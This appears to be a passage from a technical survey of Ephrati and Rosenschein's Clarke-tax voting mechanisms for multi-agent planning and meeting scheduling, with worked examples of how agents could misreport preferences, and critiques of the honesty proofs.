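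Future cost fixes both problems. A state's worth to an agent is the value of the agent's goal minus the number of moves it would still need to reach that goal from there. The starting position is then worth zero, and a state that sets an agent back has a negative worth. State 1 is worth −1 to agent 3, which would need five moves from there instead of four. State 3 wins the vote, as it is one move away from all three goals. No agent pays a tax, because state 3 would still have at least tied for first place if any one of them had not voted. If one agent's goal has to be achieved in full, the agents can toss a coin to decide who makes the last move, much as in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's semi-cooperative deals.

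Future cost only minimises the total number of remaining moves, so a state that left the agents 0, 0 and 2 moves from their goals would beat state 3. The method therefore doesn't guarantee a consensus that is "fair" in some sense, with all agents about equally far from their goals, as Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest it does, though this example turns out that way.

Under this method, how much an agent cares about its goal also has no effect on the outcome. The goal's value counts equally toward every state's worth, so it cancels out when the group compares states. Raising the value of agent 3's goal from 4 to 400 would change neither the winner nor the taxes, whereas under the all-or-nothing method that value decides the vote. The tax gives an agent a reason to report its worths honestly, but the quality of the result still depends on how the agent calculated them.

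### Generating the candidates

Somebody also has to decide which states to vote on, and different lists can lead to very different outcomes. Ephrati and Rosenschein propose a generator that pools the conditions from all the agents' declared goals. These conditions usually contradict each other. For example, W can't be in place 2 if it sits on G and G is in place 3. The generator therefore looks for sets of compatible conditions to which it can't add another condition from the pool without a contradiction. Each set describes one candidate state, and every achievable goal is part of at least one candidate.

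Read strictly, this definition excludes state 3, the winner under future cost, because the condition that R is on W is compatible with everything state 3 achieves, and adding it produces state 2. Ephrati and Rosenschein also drop state 3 in favour of state 2 when agents vote by partial satisfaction. Allowing a compromise that deliberately leaves everyone's last step undone therefore requires a generator that admits more states.

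An agent could also lie at this stage, before the vote begins. Ephrati and Rosenschein argue that it has nothing to gain by doing so. Adding false conditions might rule out useful compromises or create states that the others prefer, and leaving out real conditions might remove states the agent would have liked. These reasons suggest that a lie could backfire, but they don't prove that lying never helps the agent.

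For partial satisfaction, one can prove that an agent can't do better than to declare all of its real conditions. As the proof of honesty showed, a voter's net benefit is the best total for everyone minus the best total for the others alone. The agent can't lower the others' best total, because their conditions are on the list whatever it declares. The best total for everyone is highest when the list also contains all of the agent's real conditions. This argument fails under future cost, because an extra condition can put a block where the others need additional moves to deal with it. An agent might then be able to spoil a rival state by asking for something it doesn't want.

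A vote is useful even when a generator already has the goals, because without one there would be no tax, and agents would have an incentive to pad their goals. The generator could pick the state that meets the most conditions if the agents use partial satisfaction, or the state with the fewest moves remaining if they use future cost. But agent 1 could then add conditions that happen to be true in state 1, such as R being on W, until state 1 met more conditions than any other state. Agent 1 would achieve its whole goal without paying a tax.

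A milder use of the generator is to remove states that the group could never have a good reason to choose. It can drop a state if another is worth the same to everyone and costs less to reach. Under future cost, it can also drop a state if another is at least as close to every agent's goal and closer to at least one.

### The tax has to leave the group

In the five-voter example, the group collects 21 points of tax. Returning them to the voters, even as compensation for those who didn't get what they wanted, would destroy the incentive to be honest.

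Ephrati and Rosenschein use the future-cost vote in the blocks world to show why. When agent 1 votes honestly, state 3 wins, which is worth 1 to agent 1, and nobody pays tax. If it instead declares that state 1 is worth 5 and state 3 is worth −2, states 2 and 4 tie for first with 5 points each, and the group picks state 2. Agents 2 and 3 are now both pivotal and pay 2 each, for a total tax of 4. (If the group broke the tie in favour of state 4, agent 3 would pay the whole 4.) State 2 is worth nothing to agent 1, but an equal share of the tax gives it 4/3, more than the 1 it got by being honest.

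The tax therefore has to leave the group, which makes the voters collectively poorer. Strictly speaking, the outcome isn't Pareto optimal, because returning the money would make the taxpayers better off at nobody's expense. Ephrati and Rosenschein expect the total tax to shrink as the group grows, since a single vote becomes less likely to change the result. Later theorists looked for ways to waste less of the tax.

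The 1991 remedy is to divide the agents into separate voting groups and have each taxpayer pay someone outside its own group, for example an agent picked at random. The recipients can't influence the tax, so they have no reason to distort a vote. Instead of collecting money, the system could record the tax as a debt that an agent later works off by acting toward another agent's goal, though Ephrati and Rosenschein leave open how to enforce such debts.

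Agents whose interests affect each other have to be in the same group. One test groups agents if their goals mention the same block. A narrower test groups agents that have shared or contradictory conditions, and a broader one groups them by the plans needed to reach their goals. In an example with six agents, these tests produce three, four and two groups respectively. If the agents also have to consider the order of their moves, all six end up in one group. Nobody outside the group is then left to receive the tax, so the remedy seems to work best when agents' interests have little effect on each other.

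### Dividing the work

Before they vote, the agents must know how much of the work of moving the blocks each will have to do. Each agent can then subtract its share from the worth of a state and honestly report the remainder. The free-rider problem would return if the work were instead assigned after the vote, mostly to the agents that declared the highest worth for the chosen state. An agent could then do less work by declaring half its real worth for a state that would win anyway.

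The easiest way to divide the work is for everyone to do an equal share. Ephrati and Rosenschein also consider letting agents vote on combinations of a state and a division of work. This greatly increases the number of alternatives and often doesn't determine how to divide the work. If a move takes the same effort from every agent, all divisions of the work for a given state have the same total, so the group would have to pick one arbitrarily.

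Ephrati and Rosenschein find it more just to base an agent's share of the work on how far the chosen state satisfies the goal the agent gave to the generator. The shares are then fixed before the vote, but agents can still influence them by lying about their goals. An agent that can guess what the others want could declare a goal that gets it into the voting group but is far from the likely result. It would then have little or no work to do, and it would hope that the others' goals produce some states it likes. Equal shares avoid this, but they require an agent to work as hard for a state it dislikes as for one it wants.

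### Majorities and reluctant participants

Ephrati and colleagues later claimed two further advantages for the tax. One is that it always selects the Condorcet winner, the alternative that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. A table in the same paper contradicts this. Three users are choosing a meeting time, and their worths are as follows.

| User | Morning | Midday | Evening |
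|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | **80** | 10 | 79 |

Morning wins by one point, and user 3 pays a tax of 79. But evening is the Condorcet winner, because users 1 and 2 prefer it to morning, and user 1 prefers it to midday while the others are indifferent. The claim would be true if a head-to-head vote counted points instead of people, but then it would only mean that the winner has the largest sum.

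In the five-voter example, voters 1, 3 and 5 prefer state 1 to the winning state 3. But a majority of three to two also prefers state 2 to state 1, and another majority prefers state 3 to state 2, so the majorities form a cycle and the table has no Condorcet winner. Voters state worths so that the result reflects how strongly they feel, so overruling a lukewarm majority is not necessarily a defect. It does mean that the rule can't guarantee the outcome a majority prefers.

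The other claim, which Ephrati and Rosenschein repeated in 1996, is that the tax is individually rational, meaning that an agent does at least as well by participating as by staying out. Whether this is true depends on what happens to an agent that stays out.

The claim is correct if abstainers still have to live with the result. If voter 2 in the five-voter example stays at home, the others choose state 1, which is worth 0 to voter 2. By voting, voter 2 gets state 3 for a net benefit of 60 − 12 = 48. The same holds for every voter because declaring the same worth for every alternative has the same effect as abstaining, and the proof of honesty shows that an honest vote is at least as good as any other declaration.

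The claim fails if an agent could have kept things as they were. In the 1991 version of the five-voter table, the worths are lower, and voter 5 values the three states at 17, 2 and −19. State 3 still wins, with a total of 29. If zero represents the status quo, as it does in the future-cost method, voter 5 loses 19 by being part of the group. It pays no tax, but its vote can't prevent the loss. Adding the status quo to the ballot wouldn't help, because it would be worth zero to everybody and would lose to state 3 by 29 points.

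Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Individual Rationality and Budget Balance in VCG*, define two conditions that together rule out such losses. Removing an agent must never give the others more options, and no agent may assign negative worth to any option the others could choose without it. Auctions usually meet both conditions, since a bidder who wins nothing is no worse off than before. Decisions about a shared world often fail at least one of them. In the blocks world, for example, if agent 1 got its way, agent 3 would be one move further from its goal than when it started.

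An agent that could leave would therefore want a veto, or compensation for its loss. A veto brings back the problem in the bargaining model, where the outcome depended on a fallback whose value only the agent knew. Compensation would need a source other than the tax, which isn't available for it. Ephrati and Rosenschein also acknowledge that several agents acting together can manipulate the vote, a problem they leave for later work.

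Another problem arises when the voters are people and the tax is real money. Pivato (2011) argues in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* that the tax gives wealthier voters too much influence. Someone with plenty of money can declare a large amount for a small preference, and the mechanism treats it like a poorer person's strong preference. Pivato also rejects the assumption that, when the decision is about something other than money, a person's benefit is simply the value of the outcome minus the payment. He proposes a tax with a random element to deal with this, and different weights for the votes of richer and poorer people, so that each group has the same influence on average. The meeting scheduler of 1994 avoids initial differences in wealth by giving its users points instead of charging them money.

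## Agreement on a plan without full disclosure, 1992 to 1996

In the 1991 scheme, each agent must declare a worth for every state on the ballot. A central agent collects and counts the declarations, and somebody must list all the final states before the vote. Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledged from the start that such requirements make the Clarke tax difficult to use in practice, and they worked on these three problems for the next five years.

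The list is a problem because the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. If stacks can be any height, there are 840 ways to arrange four blocks in four places, and more than a billion ways to arrange ten. The 1991 generator keeps the list short, but it makes the lack of privacy worse because every agent must first declare its whole goal.

*Reaching Agreement through Partial Revelation of Preferences* (1992) dealt with how agents can agree without fully revealing their preferences, and *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993) dealt with the reliance on a central vote counter. *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (1994), which began as a 1992 workshop paper, removed the need to generate the alternatives before the vote. Ephrati and Rosenschein returned to the first and third of these problems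 in a 54-page article in 1996.

### Asking for less

The 1992 paper on partial revelation considered how agents can converge on the best choice for the group while keeping some of their preferences secret. The meeting example shows why this is possible. Suppose Ana and Ben have already told the assistant what each of the four days is worth to them. The assistant can then ask Carla only whether any day is worth over 3 points more to her than Monday.

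If Carla says no, Monday wins, because Ana and Ben together prefer it to every other day by at least 6 points. Nobody pays a tax either, because Ana and Ben each prefer Monday by at least 3 points, so it would still have at least tied for first place if one of them had not voted. The assistant never learns that Carla's favourite day is Wednesday. If she says yes, the assistant has to keep asking until it knows the winner and the taxes. Carla has the same reason to be honest as in an ordinary Clarke vote, as long as Ana's and Ben's reports are fixed and the assistant always reaches the result that full reports would have produced.

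Ana and Ben, however, have disclosed everything. If Carla knows how the assistant chooses its questions, she can also work out from the number 3 that one of them prefers Monday to some other day by exactly 3. Sui and Boutilier note in *Efficiency and Privacy Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* that a group can't always reach the best decision with minimal disclosure, and they study how much efficiency it must give up for more privacy.

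In *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation*, Hyafil and Boutilier consider mechanisms in which each agent reports only once, and only says which of a finite number of categories its preferences fall into. Carla might say that a day is worth "under 5" or "5 or more", for example. Without follow-up questions, the assistant sometimes has too little information to find the best day or the right tax. According to Hyafil and Boutilier, a classic result implies that such mechanisms can't make honesty a dominant strategy, and settling for Bayes-Nash honesty doesn't solve the problem. They propose mechanisms in which honesty is approximately dominant, so that an agent can gain only a little by lying.

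### Counting without a central agent

The 1993 paper on distribution presents several voting schemes that don't need a central counter. This makes the system more reliable and removes a potential bottleneck. It also helps protect privacy, because fewer agents need to know how an individual voted.

A simple way to distribute the work is to have a different agent add up the votes for each state. No counter would then see anyone's complete vote, but a counter might have an interest in the result. In the five-voter example, state 3 won with 209 points and state 1 had 161. Suppose voter 1, who prefers state 1, counts that state's votes and announces a total of 230. State 1 now wins. Without voter 1's own 63 points, state 1 would have 167, equal to the others' highest total for any other state, so voter 1 pays no tax. It gets 63 instead of 42. The tax can't deter this lie because the group calculates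 it from the same false total. Having two agents count each state's votes would expose a counter that lies on its own.

Mechanism design, the theory behind the tax, offers little help with this problem. Parkes and Shneidman point out in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that it implicitly assumes a central planner does the computation.

The 1993 paper also considers how to give some agents more influence than others. A standard way to do this is to multiply voter *i*'s declared worths by a weight wᵢ before adding them up. For honesty to remain a dominant strategy, the tax has to take the weight into account:

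tᵢ = (1/wᵢ) × [max over k of Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼdⱼ(k) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼdⱼ(k*)].

A voter's net benefit multiplied by wᵢ is then the weighted total for everyone minus a term the voter can't influence, as in the proof for the ordinary tax. If Carla's vote on the meeting counts four times, Monday scores 23, Tuesday 25, Wednesday 26 and Thursday 16. Wednesday wins and leaves Ana and Ben worse off by a total of 9 points, for which Carla pays 9/4 = 2.25. Her net benefit is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, compared with 1 for Monday. If she had to pay the full 9 points, she would do better to understate her preference for Wednesday.

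### Building a plan one vote at a time

The planning procedure replaces a single vote on final states with a series of votes on what to do next. In the version Ephrati and Rosenschein published in 1993, it works as follows:

1. Each agent makes a plan for its own goal and reveals constraints from that plan. A constraint is a condition that has to hold, such as W being on G.
2. The group combines compatible constraints into candidate sets, each of which extends a set from the previous step.
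3. The agents vote by declaring what each candidate set is worth to them.
4. The group prunes the weak candidates and continues from the rest.
5. The search stops when every new set scores below its ancestors, the sets from which it grew.

The three goals from the 1991 blocks world can serve as a small example. Agent 1 wants G in place 3 and W in place 2, agent 2 wants W on G and R on W, and agent 3 wants B on W and W in place 3. Suppose there are five places, with G in place 1, W in place 2, B in place 4 and R in place 5, and one block moves at each step. Working alone, the agents would need 1, 2 and 2 moves respectively to reach their goals. They use the future-cost method, so a state's worth to an agent is the number of moves it has saved that agent so far.

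| Vote | Candidate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G to place 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | W onto G in place 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | W to place 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | W onto G in place 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 3 | W back to place 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | R onto W | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B onto W | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the first vote, each agent proposes the next step of its own plan, and agent 1's proposal wins. Agents 2 and 3 then want the same move for different reasons, because putting W on G also puts W in place 3. In the third vote, each agent wants to complete its own goal, but doing so would move the other two further from theirs. All three candidates score below 2, so the search stops with every agent one move away from its goal. The same compromise won the future-cost vote in 1991, and no arrangement of the blocks has a higher total.

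The agents have voted on 7 candidates, although four blocks can be arranged in five places in 1,680 ways. By the third vote, however, each agent has declared every condition in its goal, so they have kept less secret than the small number of candidates suggests. In a larger problem, they would reveal less if the search stopped before their plans were complete.

To discourage lying, Ephrati and Rosenschein add a stepwise Clarke tax. The group calculates it by comparing the current result with all earlier steps, but collects it only at the end. In the example, agent 1 changes the result of the first vote. Without agent 1, the other two would have chosen a move worth 1 to them in total instead of a move worth 0. Under an ordinary Clarke tax, agent 1 would owe one point for that vote. But the final state is worth 2 to the others, as much as anything else they have voted on, so they have lost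 nothing and agent 1 owes no tax. The other two owe none either.

Ephrati and Rosenschein's Theorem 2 states that under this tax, an agent's best policy at each step is to vote honestly. The workshop paper makes the broader claim that a minor variation can make the entire procedure resistant to untruthful agents.

### Constraints that expire and worths that hide progress

Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge that temporary constraints are hard to combine. An agent that wants W on G and R on W needs the top of W clear while it moves W, but covered afterwards. If the group keeps the top of W clear permanently, the agent can't reach its goal, but if the group drops constraints too easily, one agent may undo what another still needs.

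They also acknowledge that the procedure works poorly if the agents' worth functions don't register progress. Suppose R is already on W, and G stands clear in another place. The agent then has to take R off W, put W on G and put R back. If its goal is worth 3, the three methods from 1991 assign these worths along the way:

| Method | Start | R off W | W on G | R on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
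| Partial satisfaction | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Future cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under partial satisfaction, the search stops after the first vote because the only useful move lowers the score from 1.5 to 0. The all-or-nothing method shows the agent no progress until it has finished. Only the future cost method gives a score that rises at every step.

*Divide and Conquer in Multi-agent Planning* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1994) applied the same idea to agents that share a goal and so need no tax. Planning centrally for *n* agents takes time on the order of (n × b)ᵈ, where *b* is the average number of possible moves and *d* is the length of the plan. With 3 agents, 4 possible moves and 6 steps, that is about 3 million combinations. If the goal splits into three independent parts of 2 steps each, each agent searches at most 12² = 144 combinations. The agents then merge their plans.

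In the paper's example, three agents build an arch from two columns and a crosspiece, with a small fourth block in the way. The cost of carrying a block is its length times the distance, the cost of walking is the distance, and the cost of turning a block upright is the square of its length. On their own, the agents would have costs of 7 for the left column, 2 for the right column and 14 for the crosspiece, or 23 in total. Agent 1 plans to put the small block in place 3, where the right column has to go. But it declares only that the left column must be clear, so the merged plan can put the small block in place 0 instead. The agents also mark the conditions that must stay true once the group has achieved them; the others are temporary.

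For each action in the merged plan, the agents bid their own cost of doing it, and the lowest bidder does the work. To move the small block, for example, agents 1, 2 and 3 bid 2, 4 and 6. The finished plan has a total cost of 19, because agent 2 moves a block that agent 3 had also planned to remove, and agent 3, which does no physical work, no longer has to walk to the site.

Agents with separate interests would have a reason to inflate such bids. Van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang point out in *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning* that a self-interested planner may lie about its costs or the actions it can perform. They use mechanism design to make the planners truthful.

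### When the search stops too early

The 1993 procedure combines hill-climbing with breadth-first search. Hill-climbing always moves to a better neighbouring state and stops when there isn't one, so it can stop before reaching the best state. Breadth-first search examines every option at one depth before going deeper, and it finds the best state if it discards nothing. But the group prunes weak candidates and stops when scores fall, so the procedure is certain to find the best state only if some path to it survives every vote.

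This can fail even when every agent's worth function measures its progress perfectly. Suppose R is again on W, and agent 1 wants W on G and R on W. Agents 2 and 3 want only R on W, which they already have. Taking R off W brings agent 1 one move closer to its goal but sets each of the others back one move, so the total falls from 0 to −1 and the search stops. Two more moves would have given all three agents everything they wanted and raised the total to 3.

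Agent 1 can get there by claiming falsely that taking R off W is worth 3 to it instead of 1, and that putting W on G is worth 4 instead of 2. The totals then rise from 0 to 1, 2 and finally 3. Agents 2 and 3 are as well off as at the start, so agent 1 pays no tax and gains 3 points. Theorem 2 may still hold for a single vote whose result is final, but honesty isn't a dominant strategy over the whole search.

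This lie hurts nobody, but other lies do. Suppose the first vote is between P, which is worth 0 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and Q, which is worth 1 to each. P would lead to a state worth 0 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, and Q to one worth 5 and 1. If both agents are honest, P wins and agent 1 ends up with nothing. If agent 1 claims that Q is worth 3 to it, Q wins by 4 to 3, and the group prunes P and never discovers the state worth 10 to agent 2. If the group calculates the tax only from the states it has examined, agent 1 pays 3 − 1 = 2 and keeps 3 of its 5 points, although its lie leaves agent 2 with 1 point instead of 10. To charge agent 1 for that whole loss, the group would have to repeat the search without agent 1's votes.

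Ephrati and Rosenschein are more cautious in their 1994 paper about what such a search can find. They prove that merging finds the best joint plan if each agent supplies enough alternative plans for its part. But this requires the agents to know in advance how far to search, an assumption Ephrati and Rosenschein call unrealistic. They also warn that the first complete plan the agents find may not be the best.

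A*, the algorithm that guides the merging, ranks unfinished plans by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. The first complete plan it finds is certain to be the lowest-cost one only if that estimate is never too high. Adding up the agents' separate estimates can make the total too high because it counts shared work twice. In the arch example, the estimate was 23 and the actual cost was 19. If agents start acting before the plan is complete, a shorter look-ahead makes the method more like hill-climbing, and the result may only approximate the best plan.

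Nissim and Brafman (2013) combine VCG with a planning method that finds cost-optimal plans, so they do not rely on an approximate search. They present a centralised version and a distributed one that preserves privacy. Finding an optimal plan can take a lot of computation, which the search of the 1990s was meant to reduce.

### Voting after seeing the votes

Agents that vote repeatedly can also learn from each other's earlier votes. In *Sequential mechanism design*, Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2007) study a simpler case, in which each agent reports once, after seeing all earlier reports. They show that if honesty is a dominant strategy in a simultaneous vote, it is also dominant here. Their definition of dominance compares an agent's possible reports while holding everyone else's fixed. They also find that an agent may have other dominant strategies, some of which reduce the taxes that others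 pay.

In the five-voter example, suppose voter 5, whose worths for the three states are 53, 38 and 17, votes last and sees that the others' totals are 108, 132 and 192. If voter 5 is honest, state 3 wins, and voters 2 and 4 pay 12 and 9 in tax. If voter 5 instead declares the same worth for every state, state 3 still wins but nobody pays tax. Voter 5 gets 17 either way, so it loses nothing by saving the others 21 points.

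It can just as easily harm them. If voter 5 declares worths of 83, 0 and 0, the totals are 191, 132 and 192, so state 3 still wins and voter 5 still pays nothing, but the taxes of voters 2 and 4 rise to 59 and 50. In a simultaneous vote, voter 5 couldn't be sure that such a report would leave the winner unchanged.

Voter 5 can use this to threaten voter 4, who votes earlier, with a higher tax unless voter 4 declares the same worth for every state. If voter 4 votes honestly and voter 5 carries out the threat, voter 4 gets 69 − 50 = 19. If voter 4 gives in and voter 5 then votes honestly, state 2 wins and voter 4 gets 21 without paying any tax. Voter 5 gets 38 minus a tax of 12, or 26 instead of 17. So honesty is not voter 4's best policy against a voter who reacts to its vote, even though the result of Apt and Estévez-Fernández is correct for fixed reports.

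If voter 4 expects the others to be honest, honesty is still its best policy, whatever their preferences are. Economists call this an ex post equilibrium. It is weaker than dominance, but stronger than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium because it doesn't depend on beliefs about what the others want. *Preserving Bidder Privacy in Assignment Auctions* offers this guarantee for an auction that proceeds in steps. At each set of prices, only some bidders have to report, and they name one preferred item at a time.

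Secret ballots would make the threat harder to carry out, because voter 5 couldn't check whether voter 4 had obeyed. In *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, Brandt and Sandholm consider private votes crucial to free choice for similar reasons, and they mention joint plans among the things agents might vote on. But in a step-by-step vote, even publishing only the totals could be risky. An agent that knows the totals for one set of constraints can often guess the totals for the sets built from it, and so estimate how far it can distort its next vote without changing the winner.

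## A meeting scheduler for people who may exaggerate, 1994

The 1991 vote and the step-by-step planner each settle a single problem. In an office, the same people must schedule one meeting after another, and each would like the others to be the flexible ones. Ephrati and colleagues built the Clarke tax into a scheduler for this situation, and a conference version, *Meet your destiny* (1994), appeared later the same year. This scheduler is the 1990s design closest to a shared assistant. One system serves many people, who report their own preferences instead of sending programs to report them, and nobody pays money.

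### Points instead of money

Users rate the possible times in "convenience points", and the system books the time with the highest total. It charges the Clarke tax in points and deletes the points it collects, so nobody outside the group has to receive the tax any more. From time to time, every user gets the same number of new points, because users would have a reason to distort decisions if their later income depended on them.

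A user's balance limits the rating they can give any one meeting time, but not the sum of their ratings. Someone with 7 points can give 7 to the morning and 7 to midday, but can't give 8 to either.

Ephrati and colleagues designed the scheduler for what they call a closed system, such as a company, rather than an open system, where independent people meet only when it suits them. A company can decide how many points its employees get and stop them from trading points. It keeps everyone's calendar, so it knows who is free, and its employees have a duty to attend. The scheduler therefore still has reluctant participants, as the 1991 scheme did, but they have no right to leave.

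Ephrati and colleagues also assume that points are worth roughly the same to everyone in a company. Equal allowances don't ensure this, because a parent who has to leave at four may need the points far more than a colleague who is free all day.

### Rating hours, meetings or whole schedules

In the calendar version, users rate all their free slots once for the whole planning period. When someone calls a meeting, the system adds up the participants' ratings and picks the best slot when they are all free. This is quick, but users can't say that their preferences depend on the meeting. In one example, user 1 likes evenings, and user 2 is equally happy with midday and evening but gets nightmares after seeing user 1 in the evening. User 2's ratings can't reflect this, so the system books an evening meeting for the two of them and a third user.

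In the meeting version, users rate the slots again for each meeting. User 2 can now give the evening a zero, which moves the meeting to mid-day.

Both versions book meetings in the order they are requested and never move them, which can waste good slots. Suppose there are two slots. The first is worth 11 to user 1, nothing to user 2 and 33 to user 3, and the second is worth nothing to anybody. If user 1 asks for a meeting with user 2, it takes the first slot and scores 11. When user 3 then requests a meeting of all three, it gets the second slot and scores 0. Booking the two meetings in the opposite order would have scored 44 in total. The system could avoid this problem by collecting several requests before booking any of them.

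In the schedule version, users rate complete schedules. The system commits to only the first part of the winning schedule, such as one day, then repeats the process with the remaining requests and any new ones.

| Version | Work for the system | Privacy, according to the paper | Influence of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | One pass through the slots for each meeting | Not preserved | Over hours only |
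| Meeting | New ratings of all slots for each meeting | Preserved | Over the hour of each meeting |
| Schedule | Grows with the factorial of the number of meetings | Preserved "for the most part" | Over how all the meetings fit together |

Users do much of this work too. Five meetings that share a participant fit into ten slots in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways, and nobody will rate that many schedules by hand. The privacy ranking is also doubtful. Ephrati and colleagues write later in the paper that the meeting and schedule versions also give the system direct access to everyone's calendar, and ratings of whole schedules seem to reveal more about a person than ratings of hours.

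### Mid-day, with a tax of four points

Without a tax, users of all three versions can gain by underrating or blocking every time except their favourite. Ephrati and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken. If one person does it, the others give way, but if everybody does it, there may be no time left to meet.

The table shows the meeting version with the tax. Users 1, 2 and 3 have 5, 4 and 7 points, and the winning totals are in bold.

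| User | Morning | Mid-day | Evening | Totals without this user | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7, **8**, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | **7**, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0, 4, **5** | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | **8** | 5 | | 4 |

Mid-day wins. Without user 2, morning would have won with 7 points. The other users value mid-day at only 4, so user 2 pays the difference of 3 and has a net gain of 1. User 3 pays 1 and has a net gain of 3. User 1 neither gains nor pays anything.

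Suppose user 3, who likes the morning best, falsely claims that mid-day is worth nothing by reporting (7, 0, 0). The totals are then 7, 4 and 5, so the morning wins. Without the tax, this lie would raise user 3's gain from 4 to 7. But user 3 is taxed 5 points, because the others would have chosen the evening, which is worth 5 to them, and they value the morning at 0. User 3's net gain therefore falls from 3 to 2.

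### Why the cap applies to each slot

Ephrati and colleagues also considered capping the sum of a user's ratings, but with such a cap, removing a losing option can change the winner. They illustrate this with the table that contradicted their claim about Condorcet winners, in which user 1 gave 69 points to the evening and user 3 gave 80 to the morning. User 2 has 20 points and likes mid-day and evening equally, so user 2 gives 10 to each, and morning wins by 80 to 79. If mid-day becomes unavailable, user 2 can give all 20 points to the evening, which then wins by 89 to 80.

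With a cap on each slot, user 2 can give 20 points to both times from the start. Evening wins by 89 to 80, whether or not mid-day is on the list. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A cap on the sum would damage honesty as well as this property, although Ephrati and colleagues say it would damage only the latter. Suppose mid-day and evening are really worth 20 each to user 2. If user 2 honestly splits the points evenly, morning wins and user 2 gets nothing. Giving all 20 to the evening makes it win, and user 2 gains 9 after a tax of 11.

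### Signed receipts

To give users more privacy, Ephrati and colleagues describe a variant in which the system doesn't read their calendars. Whenever it books a meeting, it gives the participants a digitally signed receipt for that slot. To arrange a new meeting, the initiator names a time window, and the participants declare their free slots within it. The system pools the declared slots. A participant who already has a meeting in one of them can remove that slot by showing the receipt. The group then votes on the remaining slots, with the same tax as before.

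A user can't gain by hiding a free slot if the others are honest. If user 3 leaves out mid-day, hoping for a morning meeting, user 2 still declares mid-day, and user 3 has no receipt that could remove it. Declaring real availability is therefore a Nash equilibrium, the same kind of guarantee as in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's bargaining models.

Telling the truth is no longer a dominant strategy, because a slot that everybody hides can't be chosen. Suppose the evening is worth 7.5 to user 1 instead of 5, and the other two users have both hidden mid-day. If user 1 declares mid-day, it wins, and user 1 gets nothing. If user 1 hides it too, evening beats morning by 7.5 to 7, and user 1 pays a tax of 7 for a net gain of 0.5.

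The variant has two other weaknesses. A user can't block a slot for a dentist's appointment, because the system issues receipts only for its own meetings. The initiator can also choose a window that suits them. Ephrati and colleagues ban such windows in the main design because users could use them to exclude slots that are only slightly inconvenient. Their proof for the receipts doesn't cover the choice of window.

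Crawford and Veloso (2004) later confirmed in *Mechanism design for multi-agent meeting scheduling* that availability is a serious obstacle. They showed that if agents with unrestricted preferences must report when they are free, no mechanism can both make honesty optimal and ensure that nobody loses by taking part. They also found that asking for preferences over entire schedules helps with honesty, which supports the version that takes the most work of the three.

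Lee and Shoham (2014) point out in *Stable Group Scheduling* that the 1994 scheduler assumes the system knows who is available. In their own model, people may stay away, and they care how many others attend. A schedule is stable if everyone invited wants to come and nobody else wants to join. No truthful mechanism, meaning one in which nobody gains by lying, can always find a stable schedule, even for two people and one time slot. Suppose each would come only if the other doesn't, and the organiser invites one of them. The person left out could have got the invitation by claiming not to mind company, because the only stable schedule would then have been to invite that person alone. Choosing between them at random doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the lie turns a chance of an invitation into a certainty.

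### What a point is worth

Theorem 1 of the 1994 paper states that all three versions are non-manipulable once they include the tax. The proof considers one scheduling decision and shows, much as in 1991, that a user can't increase their convenience minus their tax by lying. It assumes that losing a point is equivalent to losing one unit of convenience. But points are useful only for influencing later meetings, so their value depends on which meetings are still to come.

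Let λ be the convenience a user expects to gain later from one more point. The user wants to maximise v(k) − λt, where v(k) is the true worth of time *k* and *t* is the tax. Dividing by λ gives v(k)/λ − t, which is the net benefit of an ordinary Clarke voter whose true worths are v(k)/λ. The user's best report is therefore v(k)/λ, which is honest if λ is 1, exaggerated if λ is smaller and understated if it is larger.

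In the example, user 3 gains 7 − 5λ by lying and 4 − λ by reporting honestly, so user 3 does better by lying whenever λ is less than 3/4. If the balances expire after this meeting, λ is zero and user 3 gains 7 instead of 4. User 2 gains 4 − 3λ by reporting honestly, which is negative when λ is greater than 4/3. In that case, user 2 does better to claim that mid-day is worth only 2, let morning win and save the points.

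Ephrati and colleagues recognise that one meeting affects how much influence users have over later ones. They warn that users who never concede may run out of points just when they need them, and they note that after this meeting, users 2 and 3 can declare at most 1 and 6 respectively. But their proof doesn't account for this effect on later meetings.

A low balance can also stop users from telling the truth. Suppose the same three people meet again the next day, with the same worths and no new points. User 2 can now give mid-day only 1 point, and user 3 can give the morning only 6. Morning wins with 6 points to 5 each for mid-day and evening, although mid-day is still the best time for the group. Giving each user three new points would have prevented this. User 3 no longer has a dominant strategy. With 6 points for worths that range from 0 to 7, user 3 has to understate either how much more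 morning is worth than mid-day or how much more mid-day is worth than evening, and the better choice depends on how the others vote.

A user can even exploit the tax to weaken the others. Suppose user 1 starts with 8 points, though the evening is still worth only 5 to them. At the first meeting, user 1 claims it is worth 7.9. Mid-day still wins with 8 points and user 1 pays nothing, but users 2 and 3 now pay 3.9 each, leaving them with 0.1 and 3.1 points. The next day, they rate the times as honestly as their balances allow, for totals of 3.1 for the morning and 3.2 for mid-day. User 1 honestly gives the evening 5 points and wins it for a tax of 3.2. User 1 therefore gains 1.8 over the two days, even if each point counts as a full unit of convenience, but would have gained nothing by being honest on both days.

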